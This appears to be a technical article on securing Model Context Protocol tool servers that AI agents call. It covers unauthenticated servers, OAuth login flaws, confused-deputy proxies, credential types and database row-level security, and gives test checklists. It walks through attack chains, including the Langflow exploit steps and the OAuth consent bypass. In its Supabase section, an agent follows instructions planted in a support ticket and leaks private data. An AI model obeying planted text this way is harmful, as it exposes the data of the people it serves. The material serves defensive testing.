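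IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, disclosed the remaining flaw on 28 October 2026 as CVE-2026-93680, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reports that it affects every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. The fix is version 1.13.0, which turns automatic login off by default. A public module for Metasploit, a toolkit that security testers use to reproduce attacks, connects to Langflow's MCP address without a credential, starts a session and lists the tools. The module does nothing further, so it demonstrates only that the tools can be listed without a credential.

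The same bulletin covers a second critical flaw, CVE-2026-110186, that allows a stranger to run code on the server. Trent describes how the two could combine:

1. The attacker obtains a superuser session from the automatic login.
2. The attacker lists the MCP tools and finds those that create and run workflows.
3. The attacker creates a workflow containing Python code.
4. Langflow runs the code with the server's own privileges, which often means access to stored API keys and internal systems.

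Upgrading is the only fix supported by evidence. IBM offers no workaround, and turning off automatic login may not be enough, because it is unclear from IBM's bulletin whether servers with the setting off are also vulnerable. The Metasploit module's author tested the module only with the setting on. As of 30 October, neither flaw was in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to be under attack, though The Hacker News notes that six other Langflow flaws were.

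### A documentation server that is public on purpose

Suppose the sales company also runs a second tool server that lets customers' agents search its product manuals. The manuals are already on its website, so a login would protect nothing. This server has open listing and open calling by design, and it shouldn't fail a security check for that. Wiz likewise found that many servers allow anonymous access deliberately, and that the risk depends on the backend and on what the tools can do.

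To find out whether a stranger can get anything beyond the manuals from a public server, the company should check what the server's database account can read. If that account can also read customer records, only the search tool's code protects them, and that code can fail. Padilla found a document search server that pasted the user's search text straight into a database query, so a search containing a fragment of database code made the server return far more than it should have. If the account could read only the manuals, the same bug would expose only the manuals.

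A public server with a tool that fetches web pages can give away credentials that nobody stored on it. Many cloud machines can request temporary credentials from an internal address, `169.254.169.254`, which outsiders can't reach. If the documentation server has a tool that fetches any address, a stranger can ask it to fetch that one. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery. Padilla inferred that one server was vulnerable from a reply that took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3, but a failed connection could also cause a slow reply. Wiz has firmer evidence, since its researchers received temporary credentials from a small number of servers.

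The company should also write down that the server is public and who made that decision. Otherwise the next tester can't tell it from a server whose developer forgot the token check.

### An internal server that relies on its network

The company might instead leave its customer tool server without authentication and rely on the firewall to keep strangers out. If the firewall admits only one machine, and only the right program runs on that machine, the firewall identifies the caller about as well as a shared key would, and there is no key for somebody to copy.

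Most internal networks admit hundreds of laptops, any of which may be running malware, and perhaps other agents that can fetch internal addresses. A tool server that requires no credential can't distinguish these callers, so it can't refuse a particular one or log who requested which record.

Networks also change without anyone reconfiguring the tool server. The customer database in CVE-2025-61510 was meant to be internal. Censys found a server called `mac-bridge` that apparently ran on someone's laptop and was reachable from the internet through a VPN service. It offered a full command shell and access to the clipboard. CraftedSignal's *Unauthenticated Remote Access and Credential Exposure in Telnyx MCP Server* (2026) describes a server that listened on every network interface instead of loopback and did not enforce authentication, so remote attackers could trigger its tools and obtain internal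 API credentials.

The sales assistant runs on the vendor's platform, outside the company's network, so the company would have to open its firewall to the vendor's addresses to let the assistant in. If the vendor's other customers share those addresses, any of them could point their own agent at `tools.example.com`, and the firewall would let it through.

Trent advises treating any internal server that lists its tools without authentication as a security finding, which is a sensible default. A company could make an exception if only the machines that should call the server can reach it over the network, and it can check this by trying to connect from an ordinary office laptop. For a server with access to 5,000 customer records, requiring a token is easier than justifying the exception for years.

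### The no-credential check

The tester needs the owner's permission and a harmless tool to call. For the sales company, this could be `get_customer` with the number of an invented customer whom the company has added to the database. MCP servers can label tools as read-only, but the server's developer writes those labels and may get them wrong, so the tester should ask the owner as well. The check then runs as follows:

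1. Send a request for the list of tools with a valid credential, and confirm that it works. Without this step, the tester might mistake a badly formed request for a refusal.
2. Send the same request without the credential.
3. Call the harmless tool without the credential, even if the server refused to list its tools. A developer may have protected the list and forgotten the calls.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with an empty token and with a made-up one.
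5. Look for any address that gives out a session or token without a login, as Langflow's did. If there is one, use the result to call the tool.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 from every network that can reach the server, including the public internet and an ordinary office laptop.

Leaving out routine fields, the request in step 2 and a correct refusal look like this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: tools.example.com
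Mcp-Method: tools/list

{"method": "tools/list"}
```

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer resource_metadata="https://tools.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource"
```

The second line of the refusal gives a legitimate client the location of the login instructions. A server that uses API keys may omit this line and still pass the check.

| What happens without a valid credential | Result |
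|---|---|
| The server refuses both the list and the call | Pass |
| It lists the tools but refuses the call | Minor finding, unless the owner has decided that the list is public |
| It runs the tool and can reach only public data | Pass if the owner has recorded the server as public, otherwise a finding |
| It returns the invented customer | Fail |

If a server answers a request without a credential by saying that no such customer exists, it has searched the database for a stranger, so it fails just as clearly as if it had returned a record. Some servers return error messages with status 200, so that status doesn't always mean success. Some tools may ask for a personal token as an input. This keeps strangers out, but the model has to handle the token, which is a different fault.

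If one tool refuses a call without a credential, others on the same server may still accept one, since a developer may check credentials separately in each tool. The tester should repeat the call for every tool that reaches private data, or confirm in the code that one check runs before all of them.

### Scanners that still expect a handshake

The July 2026 revision removed the opening handshake that older scanners rely on. These scanners send `initialize` first and treat a valid reply as proof that they have found an MCP server. A server that supports only the new revision won't send that reply, so the scanner will probably discard it as something else. The company's report then shows no open servers, even though the server would have listed its tools for anyone who requested them directly.

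The published scans don't have this problem. Padilla ran the last one on 24 July, four days before the date of the new revision, and the scans by Zhou and colleagues, Censys and Goldberg came earlier. But anyone who repeats them with the same tools will miss more and more of the newer servers. If older servers are also more likely to lack authentication, the results will overstate the share of servers without it.

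A tester can also wrongly conclude that a server requires a credential. An older server may reject a direct request for its tools, with status 400 for example, because the request doesn't belong to a session. That rejection shows only that the server didn't accept the form of the request. Until the older servers disappear, a tester should send both versions of the request: the direct one, and the full sequence of `initialize`, its confirmation and the request for the list. A server passes only if it refuses every version it supports for lack of a credential.

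## Login flows on tool servers, and the flaws found in them

Even if a tool server refuses every request that lacks a valid token, an attacker can get in by exploiting a flaw in the login process to obtain one. A single fixed key leaves little opportunity for this, because an administrator copies it into the platform's settings once. An OAuth login has many more steps, and researchers have found mistakes at most of them.

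Suppose the sales company replaces the assistant's single key with a login for each representative. The company runs an authorization server at `login.example.com`, and the vendor's platform is at `agent.example.net`.

### From a refused request to a token

Under the current rules of the Model Context Protocol, the login runs as follows:

1. Discovery. The platform's client calls the tool server without a token. The server refuses with status 401 and gives the address of a metadata document, which names `login.example.com` as the authorization server. The client then fetches that server's own metadata, which lists the addresses for logging in and for collecting tokens.
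2. Registration. The client gets a client ID, under which the authorization server knows its name and its redirect address.
3. Request. The client sends the representative's browser to the authorization server with the request shown below.
4. Consent. The representative logs in, sees a page that names the client and the permissions it wants, and approves.
5. Code. The authorization server sends the browser to the redirect address with an authorisation code, a random string that should work only once.
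6. Token. The client sends the code straight to the authorization server and receives an access token. It may also receive a refresh token, which gets new access tokens without another login.
7. The client repeats its first request, this time with the token.

The request in step 3, without the encoding that web addresses need, looks like this:

```http
GET /authorize?response_type=code
    &client_id=https://agent.example.net/client.json
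    &redirect_uri=https://agent.example.net/callback
    &scope=customers:read
    &state=k7QeX2...
    &code_challenge=E9Melh...
    &code_challenge_method=S256
    &resource=https://tools.example.com/mcp
```

The code travels through the browser, so it can leak into a history file, a log or another program on the same computer. Three values in the request limit what an attacker can do with a leaked or misdirected code.

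Each client ID has a redirect address, which is where the authorization server may send its codes. If an attacker uses the vendor's client ID with their own address, the server should reject the request because the addresses don't match. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, from the IETF, the standards body behind OAuth, requires an exact match, except that the port number may differ when a program on the user's own machine receives the code at `localhost`.

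The `state` value ties the returned code to the browser session that began the login. The client keeps a random value in the representative's session and discards any reply that doesn't contain it. Without this check, an attacker could start a login with their own account, stop just before the end, and get the representative's browser to finish it. The assistant would then be connected to the attacker's account, and anything the representative saved would go there.

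PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) ties the code to the program that began the login. The client invents a random secret, the verifier, and puts only a hash of it in step 3:

$$\text{challenge} = \text{base64url}(\text{SHA-256}(\text{verifier}))$$

In step 6 the client sends the verifier itself, and the authorization server hashes it and compares the result with the challenge. Someone who has stolen the code doesn't have the verifier and can't work it out from the hash. An older variant called `plain` uses the verifier as the challenge, so anyone who has stolen the code and seen the original request can redeem the code.

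WorkOS, a vendor of login software, notes that a client can defend against forged logins with either PKCE or a one-time `state` value, so a missing `state` isn't always a vulnerability.

None of the three checks shows that the client is honest. An attacker who registers their own client has a registered redirect address, picks the `state` value and knows the verifier, so all three checks pass. Only the representative can then stop the login, by noticing something wrong on the consent page. Security therefore depends heavily on how easily strangers can register, and on whether the consent page appears and is informative.

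### Five revisions in twenty months

| Revision | Main login rules | How an unknown client gets an ID |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | None | Not covered |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 with PKCE; the tool server may issue tokens itself | Dynamic registration recommended |
| June 2025 | The tool server only checks tokens; clients must say which server a token is for | Dynamic registration recommended |
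| November 2025 | More ways to discover the authorization server; clients can ask for extra permissions as they need them | Metadata documents recommended, dynamic registration optional |
| July 2026 | Clients check which authorization server a reply came from | Dynamic registration deprecated |

In the worked example from the March 2025 rules (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the tool server was also the authorization server. A developer who only wanted to offer a database query therefore had to build or find a login system. In June, Model Context Protocol (2025) reclassified tool servers as OAuth resource servers. According to Parecki (2025), an editor of OAuth 2.1, this meant tool servers were no longer responsible for issuing tokens or logging users in.

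Client registration changed more slowly. Developers usually register an OAuth client by hand with each service, but MCP users connect clients to servers that the client's developer has never heard of. The March rules therefore recommended dynamic registration, in which the client sends its name and redirect address to a public endpoint and immediately receives an ID, without anyone reviewing the request.

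In August 2025 the protocol's maintainers described practical problems with this on the Model Context Protocol blog. The same desktop program on two computers creates two registrations, so administrators may see thousands of records for one application. Anybody can write to the database, and an authorization server has no safe way to tell a client that its ID has expired. Scalekit's *Announcing CIMD support for MCP Client registration*, citing Anthropic's documentation, adds that Claude registers a new client on every new connection of this kind.

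The maintainers' answer was the client ID metadata document. The client's ID is a web address, and the authorization server fetches a short file from it:

```json
{
  "client_id": "https://agent.example.net/client.json",
  "client_name": "Sales Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://agent.example.net/callback"]
}
```

Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires the authorization server to check that the `client_id` in the file exactly matches the file's address, and that the redirect address in the login request is on the file's list. According to *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, 2025), the main security benefit is that only whoever controls `agent.example.net` can decide where codes for that client ID are sent. An authorization server can also accept or reject clients by domain.

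Attackers can still publish a file on their own domain and call their client "Sales Assistant", so the current rules require the consent page to show the host name of the redirect address. Carleton and Parecki also concede that the method doesn't protect desktop programs that receive codes on `localhost`. A malicious program on the same computer can give the genuine client's web address, listen on the same port and collect the code, while the user sees the correct name. Dynamic registration has the same weakness, but metadata documents add another risk because the authorization server fetches an address chosen by a stranger and needs protection against server-side request forgery.

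The July 2026 revision mostly tightened existing rules, according to Tabata's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026). One change addresses the mix-up attack, in which an attacker who runs one authorization server gets a client to send that server a code issued by another. The client must now record which authorization server it expects a reply from. If the reply names its issuer, the client must check that the two match before sending the code anywhere. Discovery carries related risks because the client follows addresses that a tool server provides. A flaw in the official Python development kit let malicious servers redirect these exchanges and steal credentials, according to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026). Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 fixed the flaw.

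Older methods will remain in use for a while. Deprecated features stay in the specification for at least twelve months, so dynamic registration will remain there until at least July 2027. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* (January 2026) reports that only 3 of the 78 MCP authorization servers tested supported metadata documents. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) warns that older servers may not have kept up, which seems likely, though nobody has measured it well.

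### The experiment on 119 servers

The best evidence on how developers build these logins comes from Zhou and colleagues, who followed their scan of public tool servers with a hands-on test of the ones that used OAuth. They started with 2,428 and ended with 119:

- 1,310 didn't advertise a registration address. The researchers would have had to register with each by hand, so they left these out, and 1,118 remained.
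- 387 were redundant, and 32 turned out to need no login.
- 573 weren't testable. Strict enterprise access controls blocked 316 of them, 207 failed to connect or run, and 50 advertised a registration address that didn't work.
- 7 sent a reply before the user had done anything, so there was no complete login to study.

The researchers connected to the 119 servers from a code editor's agent and recorded the traffic with Burp Suite, a program that sits between client and server and can alter requests. Their Burp extension matched the request, the returned code and the token exchange of each login. It then checked for nine types of flaw, some by analyzing the recorded traffic and others by sending altered requests. The researchers confirmed every reported flaw by hand.

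| Category | Flaw | Servers (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic registration | Accepts any redirect address from an anonymous client | 114 |
| Dynamic registration | Accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 |
| Delegated login | Uses PKCE towards the client but not towards the service behind | 12 |
| Delegated login | Carries a redirect address inside `state`, where an attacker can change it | 7 |
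| Open client environment | Accepts a login without PKCE, or with `plain` | 81 |
| Open client environment | Doesn't show the redirect address on the consent page | 72 |
| Common OAuth mistakes | Accepts a redirect address other than the registered one | 28 |
| Common OAuth mistakes | Missing or predictable `state` | 3 |
| Common OAuth mistakes | Accepts the same code twice | 6 |

Every server had at least one flaw, and 115 (96.6%) had a registration flaw. Zhou and colleagues report 325 confirmed flaws in total, but their counts for the nine types add up to 335. They don't explain the difference, which is too small to affect any conclusion.

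Most of these flaws let an attacker in only under certain conditions. The most common one usually requires a victim to click a link and approve an unfamiliar client. The PKCE flaw matters mainly when an attacker can shape the login request, because a code requested with a proper challenge can't be redeemed without its verifier. But two modest flaws can be serious in combination. On one server that let agents edit documents and projects, an attacker could change the redirect address and also remove the PKCE challenge. A victim who approved the login would then send the attacker a code that anyone could redeem. This combination is listed as CVE-2025-69898, one of nine catalogued vulnerabilities from the study. Seven of the nine involved servers that openly accepted redirect addresses.

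Every MCP server in the sample had a flaw, but flaws were also widespread among ordinary OAuth providers before MCP existed. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which 97 of 100 providers left at least one known threat unaddressed, and PKCE could be bypassed on 43% of those that supported it. The bypass rate in the MCP sample was higher, at 68%, but the two studies chose their servers differently.

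### What the selection rules out

The 119 servers are 4.9% of the 2,428 and far from a random sample. Each had to let an unknown client register itself to be included, so a high rate of registration flaws was almost guaranteed. The selection doesn't fully explain the result, though, because a server could accept anonymous clients and still restrict their redirect addresses, for instance to `localhost`. Only 5 of the 119 avoided the flaw, so among public servers with working open registration, hardly any restrict where the codes go.

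The 96.6% figure can't be extended to OAuth tool servers in general. At least 114 of the 2,428 servers, or about 5%, accept any redirect address. The true share could be as high as about 46%, assuming that servers without an advertised registration address don't offer registration. The researchers couldn't test 316 servers because of their strict access controls, and these servers probably have more secure logins than the ones tested.

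The test also couldn't reach some of the best-known services. According to Cloudflare's *Static OAuth client credentials for MCP server portals* (2026), the tool servers of Slack and GitHub didn't support dynamic registration as of July 2026, so an administrator had to register a client with them first. They may have other flaws that the experiment couldn't detect.

### How a remembered approval lets a stranger in

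Many tool servers are proxies that pass each request to an existing online service. Suppose the sales company adds a calendar server that forwards requests to a commercial calendar service. That service has its own authorization server, which probably doesn't let unknown clients register. Obsidian Security tested 660 authorization servers and found that 27 (4%) supported this kind of registration, called dynamic registration. MCP also forbids the calendar server from forwarding the agent's token unchanged.

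The developer therefore builds two logins. The calendar server acts as an authorization server for agents and registers any client that requests it. It uses the second login to connect to the calendar service as a single OAuth client with a fixed ID, such as `calendar-proxy`. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 connected to another service through a second login. Such proxies probably explain much of the gap between Obsidian's 4% and the 46% of OAuth tool servers that advertise registration.

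An attacker can exploit the arrangement like this:

1. A representative connects the sales assistant to the calendar server, and approves `calendar-proxy` at the calendar service. The service remembers the approval.
2. The attacker registers a new client with the calendar server, using a redirect address that the attacker controls.
3. The representative clicks a link that starts a login for the new client. The calendar server sends the browser on to the calendar service under its usual ID, `calendar-proxy`.
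4. The service sees a logged-in user and an ID that this user has already approved, so it skips the consent page.
5. The calendar server issues its own code for the new client and sends it to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can use the calendar as the representative.

PKCE doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker's client began the login and has the right verifier. The representative once approved the calendar server, which treats that as approval of any client that sends a request. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority gets it to act for them.

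As a remedy, the Model Context Protocol's security guidance requires user consent for each client. The proxy must keep a list of the client IDs that each user has approved, and check it before forwarding the user to the service behind the proxy. If the client isn't on the list, the proxy shows its own consent page with the client's name, the permissions and the redirect address. In the example, the representative would see an unfamiliar client between steps 2 and 4, and could refuse.

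Obsidian found that adding an approval page isn't enough to stop the attack. The attacker can open the page in their own browser, approve their own client, copy the link to the service behind the proxy and send it to the victim, who never sees the page. The tool server of Square, a payments company, had this flaw. If the victim had authorised the server before, one click on the link gave the attacker access to merchant profiles, transaction history and bank account details. To prevent this, the proxy has to tie the approval to the browser. Once the user approves, the proxy sets a cookie connected to a fresh `state` value, and when the browser returns from the service, the proxy refuses any reply that doesn't match the cookie. The guidance forbids setting this cookie before the user has approved. Obsidian also got around the cookie by planting one from a subdomain under the attacker's control.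 Starting the cookie's name with `__Host-` prevents this, because browsers don't let a subdomain set such a cookie for another host.

Square's first repair restricted redirect addresses for new registrations only. Clients that had registered earlier kept working, including any that an attacker had created.

EconoTimes' *Open OAuth Dynamic Client Registration in MCP Servers* reports that the security company Salt Labs disclosed similar takeover flaws on 1 December 2026 at a social platform, a payments company and a cloud collaboration service. In each case, an attacker could get in through open registration and use a second weakness to complete the takeover. At one service, the second weakness was that an old approval of the official AI integration also worked for a malicious client. Salt's announcement didn't report any attacks using the flaws.

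### Is open registration itself a flaw?

Zhou and colleagues count it as a flaw when a server accepts arbitrary redirect addresses, and they want the specification to label dynamic registration as high-risk. Salt recommends that operators restrict registration to known clients.

Kenton Varda, a software engineer quoted by Willison (2025), argues roughly the opposite. OAuth clients used to be written for one particular service, so their developers could register in advance. Agents don't know beforehand which tool servers they will talk to, and Varda thinks dynamic registration may be among the most important things MCP introduced. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Dynamic Client Registration Protocol* also permits open registration, which it describes as a separate use case from protected registration. MCP's maintainers add that impersonation is a separate problem, which remains however clients register.

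Varda's argument seems right for a server meant for everyone's agents. Such a server has to accept unknown clients, including some that run on the web at addresses it can't list beforehand. Metadata documents add a domain name that the server can check and the user can read, but an open server will still accept an attacker's document. The consent page therefore has to replace the administrator's review used on other servers.

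In the 119-server experiment, 114 servers accepted any redirect address and 72 didn't show the address on the consent page, so at least 67 did both (114 + 72 − 119). Those servers, more than half of the sample, are flawed whether or not open registration is itself a flaw, because a stranger can register and the user can't see where the authorization code will go.

A compromise is to leave registration open but restrict the redirect addresses. Obsidian saw this work on real servers. The server accepts only `localhost`, the private address schemes of known desktop programs, and web domains the owner has approved. An attacker then has to get a malicious program onto the victim's computer, which is much harder than getting the victim to click a link.

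The sales company doesn't face this choice because its tool server has only one legitimate client, the vendor's platform. An administrator can register that client by hand and turn off open registration. Most internal tool servers are probably in the same position, and any that offer open registration may do so only because it came with the login software.

### Checks that only read

The first group of checks changes nothing on the server, so an owner can run them on a live system.

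1. Fetch the authorization server's metadata. The field `code_challenge_methods_supported` should list `S256` and nothing else. A `registration_endpoint` on a server with a handful of known clients is a finding. The metadata shows only what the server advertises, so a clean result here doesn't replace the tests below.
2. Record two complete logins with a test account. Both requests should contain an `S256` challenge, and the `state` values should be long, random and different. If `state` is missing, the login can still pass, provided that the server enforces PKCE.
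3. If the server is a proxy, look at its request to the service behind as well, which should also use PKCE. Then decode the `state` value in that request. If it contains a redirect address, note it for the second group.
4. List every registered client with its redirect address, including clients older than any restriction. Remove those that nobody recognises. Auth0, a login provider, suggests searching the registration log for bursts of new clients, unfamiliar sources and redirect addresses on unexpected domains.

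### Checks that send altered requests

In these checks, the tester tries things that the server should refuse, so the tester needs the owner's permission, test accounts and preferably a test copy of the server. If another company runs the authorization server, the tester needs its permission too. Zhou and colleagues sensibly used their own accounts and didn't use any token to reach real users' data.

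| Altered request | The server passes if |
|---|---|
| Register a client whose redirect address is on an unrelated domain that the tester owns | It refuses, or it is open on purpose and the consent page shows that domain |
| Start a login with an invented client ID | It returns an error and never asks for consent |
| Change a registered client's redirect address to another domain, then to another path on the correct domain | It refuses both |
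| Remove the PKCE challenge, then try `plain` | It refuses both |
| Redeem the same code twice | The second attempt fails |
| On a proxy, change the redirect address inside `state` | It rejects the reply |
| On a proxy, log in with a second client after the test user has approved a first | It asks for consent again and names the second client |
| On a proxy, approve a client in one browser and finish the login in another | It rejects the reply and issues no code |

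The tester should follow each attempt to its end, because some servers refuse only after several redirects and look vulnerable until then. A person also has to check the consent pages, since a script can't easily judge whether a user would notice the domain. Afterwards the tester should delete the test clients, so that people who read the registration list later don't find unknown clients with strange redirect addresses.

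## Service credentials and delegated user tokens

Even if a tool server requires a token and its login has none of the flaws found in the 119-server experiment, the token can still carry the wrong authority. The sales assistant's single key, for example, is valid but doesn't identify the representative who is asking.

### Four ways to give an agent access

Agents usually reach data under one of these arrangements:

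- A dedicated service credential identifies one agent, and only that agent uses it, for work of its own.
- A shared service credential is a single credential used for requests from many users or by many agents.
- A maker credential is the personal credential of whoever built the agent. The platform stores it and uses it for everyone who later runs the agent.
- A delegated user token is a limited, revocable token that lets the agent act for one named user.

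A shared credential is easy to mistake for a dedicated one when only one agent holds it. Suppose the company gives the sales assistant its own key. The key is dedicated when the assistant writes its summary at night, but it is a shared service credential during the day, when the assistant uses it for requests from 50 representatives. Giving each agent its own key lets the company see which agent made a call and cut off one agent without the others, but it doesn't identify the user.

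A delegated user token also differs from the user's own login. Some developers have the agent take on the user's role in a cloud account. *Agent identity and permission management*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), lists this as a common issue because the agent then has the user's full permissions for the whole session, and the audit trail no longer distinguishes the agent's actions from the user's. AWS recommends sending the user's identity as signed claims in a token instead.

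AWS distinguishes agents that act for a user from agents that act alone, for instance on a schedule or in response to an alarm. OAuth has a grant (a procedure for getting a token) for each. The authorisation code grant is the browser login described earlier, and it produces a token for one representative. The client credentials grant needs no browser and no user. The agent proves its own identity to the authorization server and gets a token for itself:

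```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.example.com
Authorization: Basic CLIENT-ID-AND-SECRET

grant_type=client_credentials
&scope=customers:read
&resource=https://tools.example.com/mcp
```

The nightly summary should get its token this way. A fixed API key gives the same kind of access without OAuth, and it usually has no expiry date.

Maker credentials don't fit this division neatly, because they often come from the authorisation code grant. The maker logs in once and approves access, and the platform keeps the refresh token and uses it for everybody. Every OAuth step works as designed, but the agent acts with the maker's authority, whoever is using it. A vendor's assurance that its agent "uses OAuth" therefore doesn't establish whose authority a request carries. Palo Alto Networks' *Risk Recommendations*, which documents a scanner for agent platforms, lists OAuth applications alongside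 service accounts and API keys as identities that an agent might use in place of the user's. The scanner rates this as a High risk, one level below an agent with no authentication.

### What one request can reach

Let $P(x)$ be everything that account $x$ may access. For a request from user $u$, through an agent with service credential $s$ or maker $m$, the reach is:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{service credential:} \quad & P(s) \\
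\text{maker credential:} \quad & P(m) \cap \text{scope} \\
\text{delegated user token:} \quad & P(u) \cap \text{scope}
\end{aligned}
$$

The user doesn't appear in the first two lines, so every user has the same reach unless the agent filters correctly. If a sales manager who oversees ten representatives had built the assistant, the numbers would be:

| Arrangement | Usual OAuth grant | Records within reach in one session |
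|---|---|---|
| Dedicated service credential, nightly summary | Client credentials | 5,000, all of which the job needs |
| Shared service credential | Client credentials, or a fixed key | 5,000 |
| Maker credential | Authorisation code, with the maker logging in | 1,000 |
| Delegated user token | Authorisation code, with the representative logging in | 100 |

With the shared key, a representative who talks the assistant into misbehaving can reach 4,900 records that belong to colleagues' customers. The same trick exposes no additional records if the assistant uses a delegated token. If it uses its maker's credentials, its access can change even when nobody changes the assistant. For example, if the manager who made it becomes head of sales, every representative can reach 5,000 records through it that same day.

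The figure of 100 records covers only one session, though. An attacker who controls the vendor's platform can collect the token of every representative who is logged in. If tokens last an hour and eight representatives have used the assistant in the past hour, the attacker can reach 800 records.

A scope such as `customers:read` permits a kind of action but doesn't limit a representative to their own 100 customers. The tool server must determine which customers belong to the representative named in the token. If a developer sets up individual logins but the tool server checks only the signature and the scope, each delegated token can still reach 5,000 records. Delegation also does little to narrow access for users who are allowed to see everything, such as the head of sales.

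### Hardy's compiler

The fault in the shared arrangement is much older than AI agents. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, a short paper from 1988, described an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers:

1. A compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX. It recorded statistics in a file there, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files in that directory.
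2. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output.
3. A user gave the name `(SYSX)BILL`, which was the file of billing information.
4. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file. The operating system found that the compiler had permission for SYSX and agreed, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources", its own permission and the user's, with no way to specify which one to use. Having the compiler check file names wouldn't have solved this, because some users had good reasons to write to other directories, and someone would have had to update the check for every new sensitive file. Tymshare instead added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, so that a request for the billing file under the user's authority would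 fail. Some programs soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant access to it, so a user can't point a program at a file without also having the right to use it.

The sales assistant's shared key creates the same problem as the compiler incident. Representative A asks about one of representative B's customers by number. The agent sends the number with its own key, and the tool server checks the key and returns the record. The customer number corresponds to the file name, and the key to the compiler's permission. But the compiler had the user's authority available and only needed a way to select it. The assistant has nothing from representative A that the tool server could verify, so even a flawless agent couldn't get the server to apply A's limits.

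A delegated token fixes this for the agent but leaves the tool server in the compiler's position. The server receives A's token, and it also holds a database password that covers all 5,000 records. It has to limit what it does with the password to what A may see. (Token exchange can carry A's identity to further services behind it.)

The same problem returns if one program holds both the representatives' tokens and the key for the nightly summary. To avoid error messages, a developer might have the program retry with the service key whenever a user's token has expired or the server refuses a request. Requests that failed with the user's token would then succeed with access to everything. Running the nightly job as a separate program, with a credential that the daytime assistant can't read, prevents this.

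Hartman argues in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* that agents are confused deputies by nature, not because of a configuration error, since text can redirect them. Hartman is right about planted instructions, but configuration still determines how much authority can be misused.

### Why the model can't replace the database's own limits

Telling the model to show representatives only their own customers doesn't stop direct calls to the tool server, and it has other problems even when everyone goes through the assistant.

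The model can't verify who is asking. The platform may supply a name, but the user can also write things the model has no way to check, such as "I'm covering for a colleague this week".

The model also decides too late whether to show a record. By then, the tool server has already sent the record to the vendor's platform, which has sent it to the model provider, and either may have logged it. The model can disclose information even without showing a record. If a user asks for the largest discount any customer has received, the model may treat the number as harmless and give it.

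Someone who wants the data can also keep trying. If the model followed the rule in 99.9% of attempts, and attempts were independent, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 tries would be

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

OpenAI, discussing a coding agent, calls instructions alone "a weak defense", and its guide recommends enforcing authorisation separately at the affected resource.

Ordinary code in the vendor's platform would be a better filter than the model. It could take the representative's identity from the login session and add it to every query, and no prompt could change that. An agent with a service credential would then filter correctly, but the key would still give access to all 5,000 records, so one bug in the vendor's code or one copy of the key could expose them all.

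The company can put the limit in the database instead. PostgreSQL, for example, has row-level security, which attaches a rule to a table and applies it to every query:

```sql
ALTER TABLE customers ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_customers ON customers
  FOR SELECT
  USING (representative = current_setting('app.user_id'));
```

At the start of each transaction, the tool server sets `app.user_id` to the user named in the verified token. A query for all customers then returns 100 rows, even if the developer forgot to add a filter. There are a few ways to get this wrong:

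- PostgreSQL doesn't apply the rule to superusers, to accounts with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute or, by default, to the table's owner. The tool server has to log in as an ordinary account.
- If the server sets the value for the whole connection and then reuses that connection, the next representative's query may run under the previous one's name.
- Any session can change `app.user_id`. This does no harm while the tool runs a fixed query, but if it accepts SQL that the model writes, the model can set the value to someone else's name first. Such a tool needs a separate database login for each user, or some other identity that a query can't alter.

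### The Supabase demonstration

Supabase hosts PostgreSQL databases and publishes an MCP server that lets developers' agents query them. In mid-2025, researchers at General Analysis showed how an outsider could use that server to extract private data. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes their account of the set-up, and Supabase later described the same attack:

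1. An attacker submits a support message that contains instructions for an AI agent.
2. A developer asks the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest support tickets.
3. The agent reads the messages through an account called `service_role`, which bypasses all row-level security.
4. The agent follows the planted instructions. It reads private data and writes it into a text field that the attacker can see.

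Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) denies that MCP bypasses row-level security, which it describes as "fully enforced", but acknowledges that the server was running with higher privileges. Both can be true because the database enforced its rules, but those rules exempted the account the agent was using. The distinction would matter little to a company whose data had leaked. Supabase also reported no known cases of customer data leaking through MCP.

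Supabase first tried to change the model's behaviour. A Supabase engineer, gregnr, explained on Hacker News that the company had begun to wrap query results in text that discourages models from following instructions inside them. The published attacks then stopped working, even on weaker models. By September, Supabase had concluded that these guardrails reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. It now advised developers never to connect agents to production data. It was also working on access tokens with permissions for particular tools and data, and on a server that would use the database's existing row-level rules.

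Delegated tokens alone would probably have changed little in this case. The user was a developer who could presumably read the whole database anyway, so $P(u)$ was about as large as $P(s)$. A scope limited to support tickets would have kept the agent from reading the other tables. Supabase's read-only mode would have blocked this attack at step 4, because the agent had to write the data somewhere. But the agent could still have read the data, and with email or web access it could have sent it out another way.

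In the discussion under gregnr's reply, a commenter called vidarh proposed a stricter rule. Whenever an agent reads text that some user wrote, it should keep only the permissions that it has in common with that user:

$$P(\text{agent}) \cap P(\text{author of the text})$$

After reading the attacker's message, the agent could do only what the attacker could do anyway. But an agent that reads messages from 20 customers would have only the permissions that all 20 share, which may be none. To avoid this, developers would have to give each message its own isolated context, which vidarh expects to be very hard to get right.

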